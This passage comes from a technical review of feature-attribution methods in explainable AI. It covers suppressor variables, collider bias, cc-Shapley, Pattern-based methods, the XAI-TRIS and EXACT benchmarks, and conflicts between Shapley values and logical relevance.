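Chen and colleagues think people mostly use explainable AI to understand a particular model, and that the scores should then reflect that model. Such scores satisfy the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for every feature that doesn't affect the model's output. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the interventional Shapley value the natural quantity for debugging.

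Haufe and colleagues concede much of this in their April 2026 paper. They describe a regulator concerned about a protected attribute, a physician concerned about confounded features, and a developer who wants to find and remove unused inputs. "No single explanation can be the answer to all three questions," they write. They also accept that most existing methods aim to find the features a model uses. They therefore claim only that the SAP is necessary for purposes that involve learning something about the target, not that a method without it is useless.

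The remaining disagreement is about how often a list of used inputs is enough. Haufe and colleagues argue that stakeholders usually also need to know how and why the model uses a feature. A developer who learns that a classifier relies on lighting needs to know how lighting relates to the classes before deciding whether to retrain it. This argument is strong for diagnosis but weaker when the developer only wants to delete unused columns. It also supports giving the developer more information, whereas a method that satisfies the SAP by setting the score of x₂ to zero gives less.

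### Features that matter only together

The exclusive-or rule creates a deeper problem, because it affects people who do want to learn about the target. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each equal to −1 or +1 with probability one half, and let

Y = X₁ · X₂.

Y equals X₂ when X₁ = +1 and −X₂ when X₁ = −1. Since X₂ is equally likely to be −1 or +1, Y is too in both cases, so X₁ alone gives no information about Y. The same is true of X₂, although X₁ and X₂ together determine Y.

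A method that satisfies the SAP must give both features a score of zero, even though a model with these two inputs is always right. Ordinary Shapley values handle the example sensibly. When both features are +1, the prediction is 1 above average. The first feature revealed adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each gets a score of 0.5.

Martin and Haufe accept this objection and use a similar example to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. In their example, the target Y is the product of two variables valued 0 and 1, so Y is 1 only if both variables are 1. Learning that X₁ = 1 therefore raises the probability that Y = 1 from 25% to 50%, which means that each feature is associated with the target, contrary to what they state. Their claim is correct if the variables instead take the values −1 and +1.

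This example requires X₂ to be exactly balanced. If X₂ were +1 in 60% of cases, X₁ alone would predict Y with 60% accuracy, and the SAP would allow a method to mark it. Exact balance may be rare, but images often come close to it. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so a single pixel may have nearly the same distribution in every class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that, in extreme cases, all the information about the class could lie in the dependencies between pixels, and they leave a definition for such cases to future work.

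*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same group, departs from the SAP in what it counts as a correct explanation. Its test images each contain a T-shape and an L-shape, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether both shapes are treated the same way. A pixel in either shape is about as likely to be bright in one class as in the other, but the study counts the pixels of both shapes as the correct explanation. That is a reasonable choice, but a method that strictly followed the SAP would mark none of those pixels.

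### Collider bias

Suppressors and exclusive-or features are both independent of the target on their own, but become informative about it once another feature is known. To mark one as important but not the other, a method needs information about why this dependence appears.

For suppressors, the reason is collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as a blood glucose reading, which depends on both diabetes and breakfast. Even if the causes are unrelated in the population, they become dependent among people with the same reading, which is why carbohydrates got a negative Shapley value in the breakfast example.

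Martin and Haufe's numbers show how strong this effect can be. Diabetes has a probability of 15%, carbohydrate intake averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 25, and the two are independent. In symbols, the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | G, C) = σ(0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 105) − ln(17/3)),

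where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and 17/3 is the ratio of healthy to diabetic people.

Suppose a patient has a reading of 135. If the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it. The reading is closer to the value expected with diabetes, and the probability of diabetes is about 66%. If the patient ate 100 units, the expected readings are 125 and 165. The reading is then much closer to the value expected without diabetes, and the probability falls to 0.3%. The meal changes only how a doctor should interpret the reading.

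### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe propose to solve the problem with *causal context Shapley* values, or cc-Shapley. They separate the feature under study from the other features, which they call its context. An ordinary Shapley calculation observes the context. Theirs intervenes on it, which means setting the context features to chosen values regardless of their usual causes. They write this as do(S) and define the importance of feature Xⱼ in the context S as

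I_do(S)(Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The cc-Shapley value is the weighted average over every possible context,

φ_cc(Xⱼ) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × I_do(S)(Xⱼ),

where n is the number of features and S runs over all sets that exclude Xⱼ. The weights are the same as for ordinary Shapley values.

In the breakfast example, intervening on glucose would mean setting it to 135 regardless of what the patient ate or whether they have diabetes. The glucose level would no longer be evidence about either cause, so learning about the breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes. More generally, intervening on a variable cuts the links from its causes, so it cannot make those causes dependent on each other.

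The calculation must treat the feature being scored as an observation. If it also set glucose by intervention when scoring glucose, glucose would get no credit, because changing a patient's glucose does not change whether the patient has diabetes. An earlier method, do-Shapley, sets the scored feature by intervention and gives both glucose and carbohydrates a score of zero. Martin and Haufe also tested the causal Shapley values that separate direct from indirect effects, and found that these still give carbohydrates a negative score.

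For the patient with a glucose reading of 135, the scores are as follows.

| | 60 units of carbohydrate | 100 units of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of diabetes | 66% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary Shapley, glucose | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Ordinary Shapley, carbohydrates | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| cc-Shapley, glucose | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| cc-Shapley, carbohydrates | 0 | 0 |

The new scores remove the misleading suggestion about breakfast. However, Martin and Haufe acknowledge that, unlike ordinary Shapley values, the new scores do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the 15% average. In the right-hand column, the probability is far below average, yet no feature has a negative score. A doctor could not learn from these scores why the computed risk was so low, because the reason is the large breakfast.

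For the exclusive-or example, the cc-Shapley scores depend on which variables cause which. If X₁ and X₂ are switches that control a light Y, both are causes, and cc-Shapley gives each the same score as ordinary Shapley values. But the same data could come from encryption. Let Y be a secret one-bit message, X₂ a random key, and X₁ = Y · X₂ the coded message. Multiplying the coded message by the key recovers Y, so the best model is again X₁ · X₂, and every combination of values is as common as before. In this case the key is a suppressor, and cc-Shapley gives it a score of zero but gives the coded message a nonzero score. Because the data and the model are identical in the two cases, no method that uses only the data and the model could tell them apart.

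The coded message on its own is independent of the secret, so marking it violates the SAP as Haufe and colleagues define it. Martin and Haufe prove a slightly different condition, that any feature not connected to the target in the causal diagram gets a score of zero. Two variables are connected if one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or if they share a common cause. This condition matches the SAP only if every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the diagram, an assumption called faithfulness, which exclusive-or rules violate. The reply therefore supports a revised condition that replaces marginal association with causal connection.

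### What the method needs to know

The revised condition is harder to check because it requires the causal diagram. Martin and Haufe assume the diagram is known and no hidden variable influences several of the others. They admit finding a valid diagram usually takes expert knowledge. If an analyst drew the breakfast diagram with an arrow from carbohydrates to diabetes, the method could attribute to breakfast an effect it does not have.

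Algorithms can recover the diagram in special cases. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random systems with eight features, linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise, which allowed an existing algorithm to infer the diagrams from data. They then measured how adding a second feature as context changed the importance of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's importance greatly, while intervening on it had no effect. This confirms the theory under favourable conditions, but provides little evidence of how the method would perform with a wrong diagram.

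In another simulation, the risk of diabetes rises with body mass index, from about 12% at an index of 25 to 27% at 35. The model's inputs also included blood glucose and average blood sugar, both of which depend on diabetes and on body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high index lowers the risk, and cc-Shapley restored the correct direction. The ordinary scores do not violate the SAP, because body mass index is associated with diabetes. Collider bias can thus mislead a reader even when every marked feature is relevant.

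The researchers predicted the level of a protein called PKA from real measurements of proteins in cells, and used a published causal diagram. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or negative role, while cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. The correct scores for these data are unknown, and the calculation assumed the published diagram was correct, so this is more an illustration than a test.

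Images are a further obstacle, because a causal diagram needs variables with a fixed meaning, such as a patient's blood glucose. A given pixel may show a horse in one photograph and the sky in the next. The exact method also needs rapidly more computation as the number of features grows. With 20 features, each feature has 524,288 possible contexts, and the method fits two models for each context.

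Finally, cc-Shapley describes the target instead of any particular trained model, because Martin and Haufe wanted to focus on the process behind the data. Two hospitals with very different diabetes models would get the same scores if their patients came from the same population, even if one model relied on a meaningless record number.

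## Suppressing false attributions, and what it leaves undone

cc-Shapley removes false scores by using a causal diagram, which analysts often don't have. An older remedy needs only the model and its data. Haufe and several colleagues introduced it in 2014 for linear models of brain activity, under the name Pattern, and two methods from 2025 extend it to non-linear models. With these methods one can see how much an explanation improves once the false scores are gone.

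### From weights to patterns

A linear model computes an output from the features. Pattern reverses the direction and asks how much each feature tends to rise when the output rises. It replaces the model f(x) = wᵀx, where w is the list of weights, with

x = a f(x) + ε,

where a holds one score per feature and ε is the part of the features that the output does not account for. The best-fitting scores are

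aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x)).

An analyst needs the weights w and the matrix Σ of covariances between every pair of features. Their product Σw contains each feature's covariance with the output. Dividing by the output's variance rescales every score equally.

In the two-feature example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the signal and 0.8 from the noise), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The optimal weights are 0.703 and −0.711, so

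Cov(x₁, f) = 0.703 × 1.8 − 0.711 × 0.506 ≈ 0.91,

Cov(x₂, f) = 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

A high x₂ lowers the output through its own weight. But x₁ tends to be high at the same time, which raises the output by the same amount, and the suppressor gets a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues prove that this happens for every noise variance and correlation in the example. (Their formula for x₁ leaves out the variance of the signal and would give 0.20 instead of 0.91, but the zero is unaffected.)

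The cancellation is no accident. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues write the features as mixtures of a signal ς, which is the target, and a distractor ρ, which is unrelated to it:

x₁ = a₁ς + d₁ρ and x₂ = d₂ρ.

The output of a linear model then contains the distractor multiplied by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. In a good model, w₂ makes this sum zero. Since x₂ is all distractor and the output contains none, the two are uncorrelated, so Pattern gives x₂ zero. This is true even if d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.1, when the weight of x₂ must be −10 times that of x₁. Age likewise gets zero in the hospital model, because the risk score depends only on how far a patient's blood pressure exceeds the average for their age, which is unrelated to age.

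For any linear model fitted by least squares, Σw equals the list of covariances between the features and the target, so Pattern gives zero to suppressors, which don't covary with the target. With other weights, a suppressor can still get a nonzero value. If a classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂, for example, the covariance of x₂ with its output is 0.51, so Pattern marks x₂ even though the classifier doesn't use it and the target doesn't depend on it. Haufe and colleagues accordingly claim the SAP for Pattern and its successors only "under well-defined conditions".

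Neuroscientists routinely use the transformation. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of brain connectivity from four experiments, because the raw weights have no direct physiological meaning. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age from brain connectivity, and notes that the resulting scores are covariances with predicted age, not actual age. This distinction matters more when the model's predictions are less accurate.

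### PatternGAM

An additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a weight. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines it as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D),

where each fⱼ is a "shape function". Many people regard such models as interpretable because they can plot every curve. But in an additive version of the hospital model, the curve for age would slope downwards, and a doctor might conclude that the disease becomes rarer with age.

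Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, adapt Pattern by using the covariance between each feature's curve and the model's total score on the scale where the curves add up. Curves can have any scale, however, which makes these numbers hard to compare. Their method, PatternGAM, therefore fits a separate logistic regression for each feature, which predicts the target from that feature's curve alone. The new curve is

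bⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + dⱼ,

where bⱼ and dⱼ come from the regression. Age alone does not predict the disease, so its bⱼ is close to zero and its curve becomes flat. The standard deviation of the new curve serves as the feature's global score.

Using MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, Clark and colleagues compared the old and new curves for a model that predicts death. One feature was a classical suppressor, which had a curve in the additive model but carried no information about mortality. Another was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. A third predicted mortality on its own, but the additive model did not use it.

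The third case shows that PatternGAM has moved towards describing the target. A curve for this feature helps a doctor who wants to know which measurements are associated with death, but an engineer who asks what the model uses would count it as a false positive. If a feature both carries some information and corrects for noise, its original curve mixes the two roles, and multiplying the curve by bⱼ rescales the mixture without separating it.

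### PatternLocal

Neural networks may use a feature differently from one input to the next, so a single list of patterns is not enough. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduced PatternLocal, a three-step method for explaining individual predictions, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*.

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around the input, using LIME, a version of SHAP or the gradient. Call its weights w. For images, the user may first simplify the input, for example by dividing it into patches called superpixels. Write h(x) for the simplified input.
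2. Run the linear model on real cases from the dataset to get ỹ = wᵀh(x) for each one.
3. Find the scores that best reconstruct those cases from ỹ, counting cases more heavily the closer they are to the input.

In symbols, the third step is

a = argmin_u E[Π(x) ‖h(x) − uỹ‖²] + λ‖u‖²,

where Π(x) is the weight for closeness and λ controls a penalty that shrinks the scores. If the features and ỹ are centred at zero, the solution is

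a = Cov_Π(h(x), ỹ) / (Var_Π(ỹ) + λ).

This is the Pattern formula with covariances from the neighbourhood of one input. The second step needs real cases rather than LIME's altered copies, because random alterations destroy the correlations that reveal a suppressor.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and the class is the sign of s₁s₂. The distractor d obscures both signals, and x₃ measures it exactly. The ideal function is

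(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂.

At an input with s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the features are 3, 0 and 1. The gradient is proportional to (1, 2, 1), which makes x₃ look as important as x₁. PatternLocal replaces the entry for x₃ with the covariance of x₃ and ỹ, which is the variance of d times (w₁ − w₂ + w₃). The sum in brackets is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the same cancellation occurs at every other input. The scores for x₁ and x₂ stay at 1 and 2.

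The derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, so it works only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small neighbourhood, the data are spread about equally in all directions, the covariances become proportional to the weights, and x₃ again receives a nonzero score. For instance, if s₁, s₂ and d are all normally distributed with variance 1, and the closeness weight is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the three scores are in the ratio 7:11:2. The suppressor x₃ has 10% of the total, compared with 25% under the gradient and zero in the ideal case. PatternLocal therefore involves a trade-off between explaining one particular input and removing suppressors.

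The example also departs from the SAP. The class follows an exclusive-or rule, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone is associated with it. PatternLocal marks both, which seems right, but without causal information it would also mark the key in the encryption example.

### Two benchmarks with known answers

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built images in which the informative pixels are known in advance. Each dataset contains 40,000 grey images of 64 × 64 pixels, and each image combines a shape with a noisy background. The shapes are a T and an L made of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. There are four tasks:

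- *Linear.* One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right.
- *Multiplicative.* The shapes are in the same places, but they multiply the background instead of being added to it.
- *Exclusive-or.* Every image has both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.
- *Rigid.* The image contains a T or an L at a random position and in one of four orientations.

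The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates the suppressors by making nearby pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape contains some of the same noise as a pixel inside it. A network can subtract this shared noise, which makes the shape easier to detect.

The correct explanation is the pixels in the shape. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it includes the positions of both shapes, because an empty top-left corner is as informative as an L at the bottom right.

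The second benchmark uses brain scans. According to Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, it starts from magnetic resonance images of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The researchers insert three to five artificial lesions into each image slice, all of the same type, and a network has to decide whether they are regular or irregular. The type depends on compactness,

c = 4π × area / perimeter²,

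which is 1 for a circle and 0.79 for a square. Regular lesions have a value of at least 0.8 and irregular ones at most 0.4. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that doctors associate with ageing and neurodegenerative disease. Healthy tissue around a lesion can act as a suppressor by helping the network subtract the brain structure underneath.

Both benchmarks compare a heatmap with the known correct pixels in two main ways. **Importance mass error** is the share of the total absolute score that falls outside the correct pixels, from 0 (best) to 1. **Earth mover's distance** treats the scores as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to spread it evenly over the correct pixels. Work is the amount moved times the distance, divided by the largest distance between any two pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues report this value directly, so lower is better, while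 the XAI-TRIS paper subtracts it from 1.

### What the benchmarks found

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model. In most cases, heatmaps were worse with smoothed backgrounds than with independent noise, as one would expect if suppressors were receiving false scores. On the exclusive-or and rigid tasks with smoothed backgrounds, nearly all methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge-detection formula that does not use the model. High accuracy also did not guarantee consistent explanations. Two types of network classified the rigid images with smoothed backgrounds with 99.5% and 100% accuracy, but their heatmaps differed considerably in quality.

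The XAI-TRIS tests included PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues designed in 2018 to carry patterns backwards through a neural network. Both methods did well on the linear task but badly on the rigid task, where the shapes move. They were the best methods on the exclusive-or task, apparently because they learn the complete outlines of both shapes, which appear in every image.

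PatternLocal improves on this record. Gjølbye and colleagues compared it with LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods on networks with over 90% accuracy, and PatternLocal clearly outperformed the others on most of the exclusive-or and rigid datasets. The exception was the rigid task with smoothed backgrounds, where it still beat the other attribution methods but two edge detectors, the Laplace and Sobel filters, matched or beat it. The researchers attribute this to the shapes' sharp edges, which edge filters find easily.

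Another experiment gives better evidence that PatternLocal works for the intended reason. It used small exclusive-or images with a fixed signal strength and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every method got worse except PatternLocal, which stayed about the same.

On the brain scans, the outcome depended on which scores were included. The table shows the average error for all scores and for only the strongest (above 0.9 on the methods' normalised scale).

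| Method | Earth mover's distance, all scores | Importance mass error, all scores | Earth mover's distance, strongest only | Importance mass error, strongest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

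With all scores included, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and worse than every other method, including both edge filters. It had the lowest earth mover's distance when only the strongest scores were kept, but 83% of its importance still fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients. The integrated gradients figure varied widely between images (standard deviation 0.43).

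Gjølbye and colleagues consider the second comparison more realistic, because people look mainly at the brightest regions. They also point out that PatternLocal and LIME scored whole superpixels here, which cannot follow the edge of a lesion. Both points are reasonable, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods across the two benchmarks. PatternLocal's strongest scores covered only 2.5 superpixels per slice on average, so it probably missed some of the three to five lesions in many images.

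Another reason for caution is that the results indicate what PatternLocal can achieve under good conditions, rather than what a user should expect. The researchers tuned each method's settings on validation images by minimising the earth mover's distance to the correct answer. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and the plain gradient had none. A hospital would have no correct answers to tune on, and the choice of neighbourhood matters a great deal, as the three-feature example shows.

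The method also needs representative data near each input. It works best when a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image, which is truer of aligned medical scans than of holiday photographs. In a test on brain recordings of people imagining movements, it produced physiologically plausible maps, but nobody knows the correct maps for those recordings. The researchers say that such maps "should be seen as suggestive rather than definitive".

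### Empty maps and one-pixel maps

Suppose a future method did better and never marked an irrelevant feature. Its explanations could still be useless.

A method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies the SAP automatically. Pattern does this for the exclusive-or rule Y = X₁ · X₂, because a perfect model's output has zero covariance with each feature. According to Martin and Haufe, this happens because Pattern and its successors essentially fit each feature to the target separately, which also protects them from collider bias.

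Suppressing false attributions does not require a map to mark features that matter. The empty map would violate Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom, because changing X₁ alone reverses the model's output.

Requiring at least one nonzero score would not help much, since a method could meet that requirement by marking a single informative pixel. For example, a 64 × 64 pixel image might have two equally informative pixels that are 40 pixels apart. The largest distance between any two pixels in that image is about 89 pixels.

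| Heatmap | Importance mass error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half the importance on each informative pixel | 0 | 0 |
| All the importance on one informative pixel | 0 | 0.22 |
| Half the importance right beside each informative pixel | 1 | 0.01 |
| No importance anywhere | undefined | undefined |

Importance mass error gives the one-pixel map a perfect score. Earth mover's distance penalises it because half the importance has to move 40 pixels, which gives a distance of 20/89. The third row shows the opposite problem, where a map that misses both pixels by the smallest possible amount gets the worst possible importance mass error and a nearly perfect earth mover's distance.

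However, there is a good reason to tolerate omissions. Clark and colleagues observe that a model may use only some of the informative pixels, and that an explanation showing only those would be equally correct. In the linear task, a network could use only the top-left corner, answering "T" if there is a T and "L" if there isn't. A heatmap that left the bottom-right corner blank would then be correct, but a metric that required both shapes would penalise it. The XAI-TRIS paper therefore added a measure based on importance mass. For PatternGAM, Clark and colleagues likewise used a new version of earth mover's distance that ignores omissions.

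The defence holds only if the model ignored the missing pixels, and a benchmark cannot establish that from the data alone. It fails for the exclusive-or task because one shape on its own gives no information about the class, so a network that classifies nearly every image correctly must use both. A map that showed only the T would be wrong about every such network, yet its importance mass error would be 0. A test can distinguish a harmless omission from a false negative only by measuring what the model uses.

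### Maps that ignore the model

A method could present the covariance between each feature and the target as its explanation of a model. It would satisfy the SAP for any model, because a feature that is independent of the target always has zero covariance with it. But its scores would be the same for a trained network, an untrained network and a random number generator.

The two-feature example makes the contrast with Pattern clear. The table gives correlations, which are covariances rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

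| Classifier | Accuracy | Pattern: x₁, x₂ | Correlation with target: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both features optimally | 97% | 0.85, 0 | 0.75, 0 |
| Uses only x₁ | 87% | 1.00, 0.53 | 0.75, 0 |
| Uses only x₂ | 50% | 0.53, 1.00 | 0.75, 0 |

In this example, the correlations with the target never mark the suppressor, whichever classifier is used, because they don't depend on the classifier. For the same reason, they can't reveal that the third classifier is worthless. Pattern's scores do change with the classifier, but they mark the suppressor for the two suboptimal classifiers.

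The benchmarks offer little protection against this. In the linear, multiplicative and exclusive-or tasks of XAI-TRIS, the correct pixels are the same in every image, so a method could score perfectly on both metrics by returning the same picture of a T and an L for every image and network. Only the rigid task, where the shapes move, would expose such a method. PatternNet's success on the exclusive-or task is therefore less impressive, since learning the two fixed shapes was enough.

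An explanation of a model must therefore depend on that model as well as mark only relevant features. Randomisation tests check for this dependence by scrambling a model's weights and measuring whether its heatmaps change. This matters in practice, since *Feature salience* reports that heatmaps highlighted a watermark even when the models had never seen one in training.

A scientist who only wants a list of genes associated with a disease may not mind the lack of dependence. But the model then contributes nothing to the explanation, and the scientist could have found the genes with less work by using ordinary statistics, such as correlations.

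### Wrong signs and wrong order

A map can depend on the model and mark the right features but still get their directions wrong. If the hospital's attribution method gave blood pressure a negative score and age a zero, it would satisfy the SAP. The doctor would learn that blood pressure matters but wrongly conclude that lowering it makes the disease more likely. XAI-TRIS would not detect the mistake, because both of its main metrics use the absolute values of the scores.

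The right sign can depend on the question. In the variant of the two-feature example where x₂ contains a trace of the signal, the optimal weight of x₂ is −0.70, but its Pattern score is positive and one twentieth as large as that of x₁. The weight is negative because raising x₂ alone would lower the output, while the Pattern score is positive because x₂ tends to be slightly higher in the positive class. Both signs are correct, but a reader who confuses them will be misled whichever one a method displays. The same choice arises when PatternGAM is applied to the MIMIC-IV feature that the model uses in the opposite direction. Doctors studying mortality need the corrected sign, while an engineer predicting how the model's output will change when a record is edited needs the original one.

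The order of the features can also be wrong. Pattern scores are covariances, so they depend on units. Recording a drug dose in milligrams instead of grams multiplies its score by 1,000 and could move it from last place to first, even though the patients and predictions are the same. Dividing each score by the feature's standard deviation removes this problem, but the analyst has to choose to do it. Both benchmarks label each pixel only as informative or not, so they cannot test whether the most informative pixel has the highest score.

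In each of these cases, the scores lack a defined meaning. A reader who wants to compare two features, or to know what happens when one of them increases, needs a method whose scores measure a stated quantity in stated units.

### Where the model looked and what it found

Suppose a heatmap of a brain scan covers every lesion, leaves the healthy tissue blank, and correctly shows which pixels the network used. A radiologist could not tell from the heatmap whether the network had classified the lesions as regular or irregular. If the network misclassified a round lesion as irregular, the correct heatmap might look exactly the same, because the network would still have used those pixels.

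The exclusive-or images are an extreme case, because the correct map shows the same T and L whether both shapes are bright, both are dark, or one is bright and the other dark. The map therefore doesn't distinguish the two classes, and it omits the comparison between the shapes' brightness, which alone determines the class.

The metrics can even give a less informative map a higher score. Clark and colleagues compared several styles of explanation and found that earth mover's distance gave its lowest score to a map that traced only the outline of a shape. But the outline is arguably what matters most for telling a T from an L, or a round lesion from a jagged one.

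Haufe and colleagues describe features with high scores, under methods that satisfy the SAP, as "sensible starting points, if not solutions". For a radiologist, the starting point would be the location of the lesion, which is often already obvious. The radiologist still lacks a statement of what the network detected there, such as a jagged border, and evidence that this changed its answer. They could check such a statement against the scan and disagree with it, whereas a correctly placed bright patch gives them much less to disagree with.

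## Formal conditions proposed as sufficient, and proofs of their limits

Removing false scores does not guarantee a good explanation, but a stronger formal property might. The main candidates are axioms from game theory for dividing credit and definitions from logic of when a set of features determines a prediction.

### What the axioms allow

An axiom is a rule that an attribution method must follow for every model and every input. Sarpong and Commey list the four that define the Shapley value:

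- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that always contribute the same amount get the same score.
- **Null player.** A feature that never contributes anything gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity.** If one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Only one way of dividing credit satisfies all four conditions. The proof starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of a certain team is present and 0 otherwise. The null-player rule gives players outside the team zero, and symmetry and completeness give each team member an equal share of the 1. Every other game is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity determines its scores too.

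Weaker sets of axioms allow useless methods. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a method can give every pixel the same score and still conserve the total, vary continuously and treat identical functions identically. In the hospital example, such a method could divide the 70-year-old patient's score of 0.30 into 0.10 each for blood pressure, age and the random record number. This satisfies completeness, symmetry and linearity, and violates only the null-player rule, because the model ignores the record number. Giving 0.15 each to the two features the model uses would satisfy the null-player rule and violate only linearity, but a doctor still would not learn which feature mattered more. A method that scores every feature zero violates only completeness.

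The four axioms together exclude all these methods, but they don't determine the game. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so each scores ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the baseline, so the scores are 0 and 1. Both pairs of scores satisfy every axiom, as do the hospital patient's scores of +3.00 and −0.70 with an all-zeros baseline. Haufe and colleagues therefore regard axioms as useful sanity checks that do not define a correct explanation.

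### Sets of features that settle a prediction

Logic offers a more direct definition of what matters. Suppose a hospital has two tests for a disease, and a simple model raises an alarm if

- the patient is over 65 and test A is positive, or
- the patient is 65 or younger and test B is positive.

In symbols, the alarm is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), where x₁ means "over 65" and x₂ and x₃ are positive results on tests A and B.

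A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is necessary, as the term is used here, if changing its features can change the prediction while all other features stay the same. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), who use the Boolean function above in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, look for minimal sets, which would no longer be sufficient or necessary if any feature were dropped. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which they note is equivalent to belonging to at least one minimal necessary set.

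The first patient is over 65, with a negative test A and a positive test B, so the model raises no alarm. Age and test A are sufficient for this prediction, because the model doesn't use test B for patients over 65. Changing either age or test A would set off the alarm, but changing test B would not. Test B is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, even though the model's function depends on it.

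The second patient is also over 65, but both tests are positive, so the alarm sounds. Age and test A are again sufficient together. The two tests are also sufficient together, because the alarm would sound at any age. All three features are therefore relevant.

These definitions are all-or-nothing. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes graded versions for causes. The probability that x is a necessary cause of y is the probability that y would not have happened without x, among cases where both happened. The probability that x is a sufficient cause of y is the probability that x would have produced y, among cases where neither happened. If all eight combinations of age and test results are equally common, a positive test A is a necessary cause of the alarm in two thirds of the cases where both occur. The exceptions are younger patients with two positive tests,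 whose alarms depend on test B.

### Where Shapley values and logic disagree

Huang and Marques-Silva compare logical relevance with exact Shapley values, assuming that all input combinations are equally likely. The average output is then ½, and the two patients get the following scores.

| Feature | First patient (no alarm) | Relevant? | Second patient (alarm) | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
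| Over 65 | −1/4 | yes | 0 | yes |
| Test A | −3/8 | yes | +3/8 | yes |
| Test B | +1/8 | no | +1/8 | yes |

Test B gets a positive score for the first patient because the Shapley calculation sometimes reveals it before age. While age is unknown, the patient might be 65 or younger, so a positive test B raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.75. Age gets a score of zero for the second patient because learning that the patient is over 65 raises the expected output when only test A is known and lowers it by the same amount when only test B is known.

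An irrelevant feature does not outscore a relevant one for the same patient in either case. Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can do so when there are four features. Suppose the hospital adds a test C, which raises the alarm if it is positive and tests A and B are both negative. For a patient over 65 with three positive tests, the minimal sufficient sets are the same as before, so test C is irrelevant and age is relevant. But test C scores 1/24, and age still scores 0. A follow-up report, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), gives a general proof that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one.

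Another report in the series, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), anticipates the objection that the counterexamples are small artificial classifiers rather than practical ones. Even small counterexamples disprove the claim that Shapley values always respect logical relevance. But small Boolean functions with equally likely inputs give little idea of how often a hospital would encounter the problem.

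The other objection, that Shapley values have several definitions, is stronger. Suppose the game assigns a set of revealed features the value 1 if they are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Age, test A and test B then score ½, ½ and 0 for the first patient, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 for the second. These scores agree with logical relevance for both patients. The axioms are therefore compatible with logical relevance, and the conflict comes from using the average output as the value of a set.

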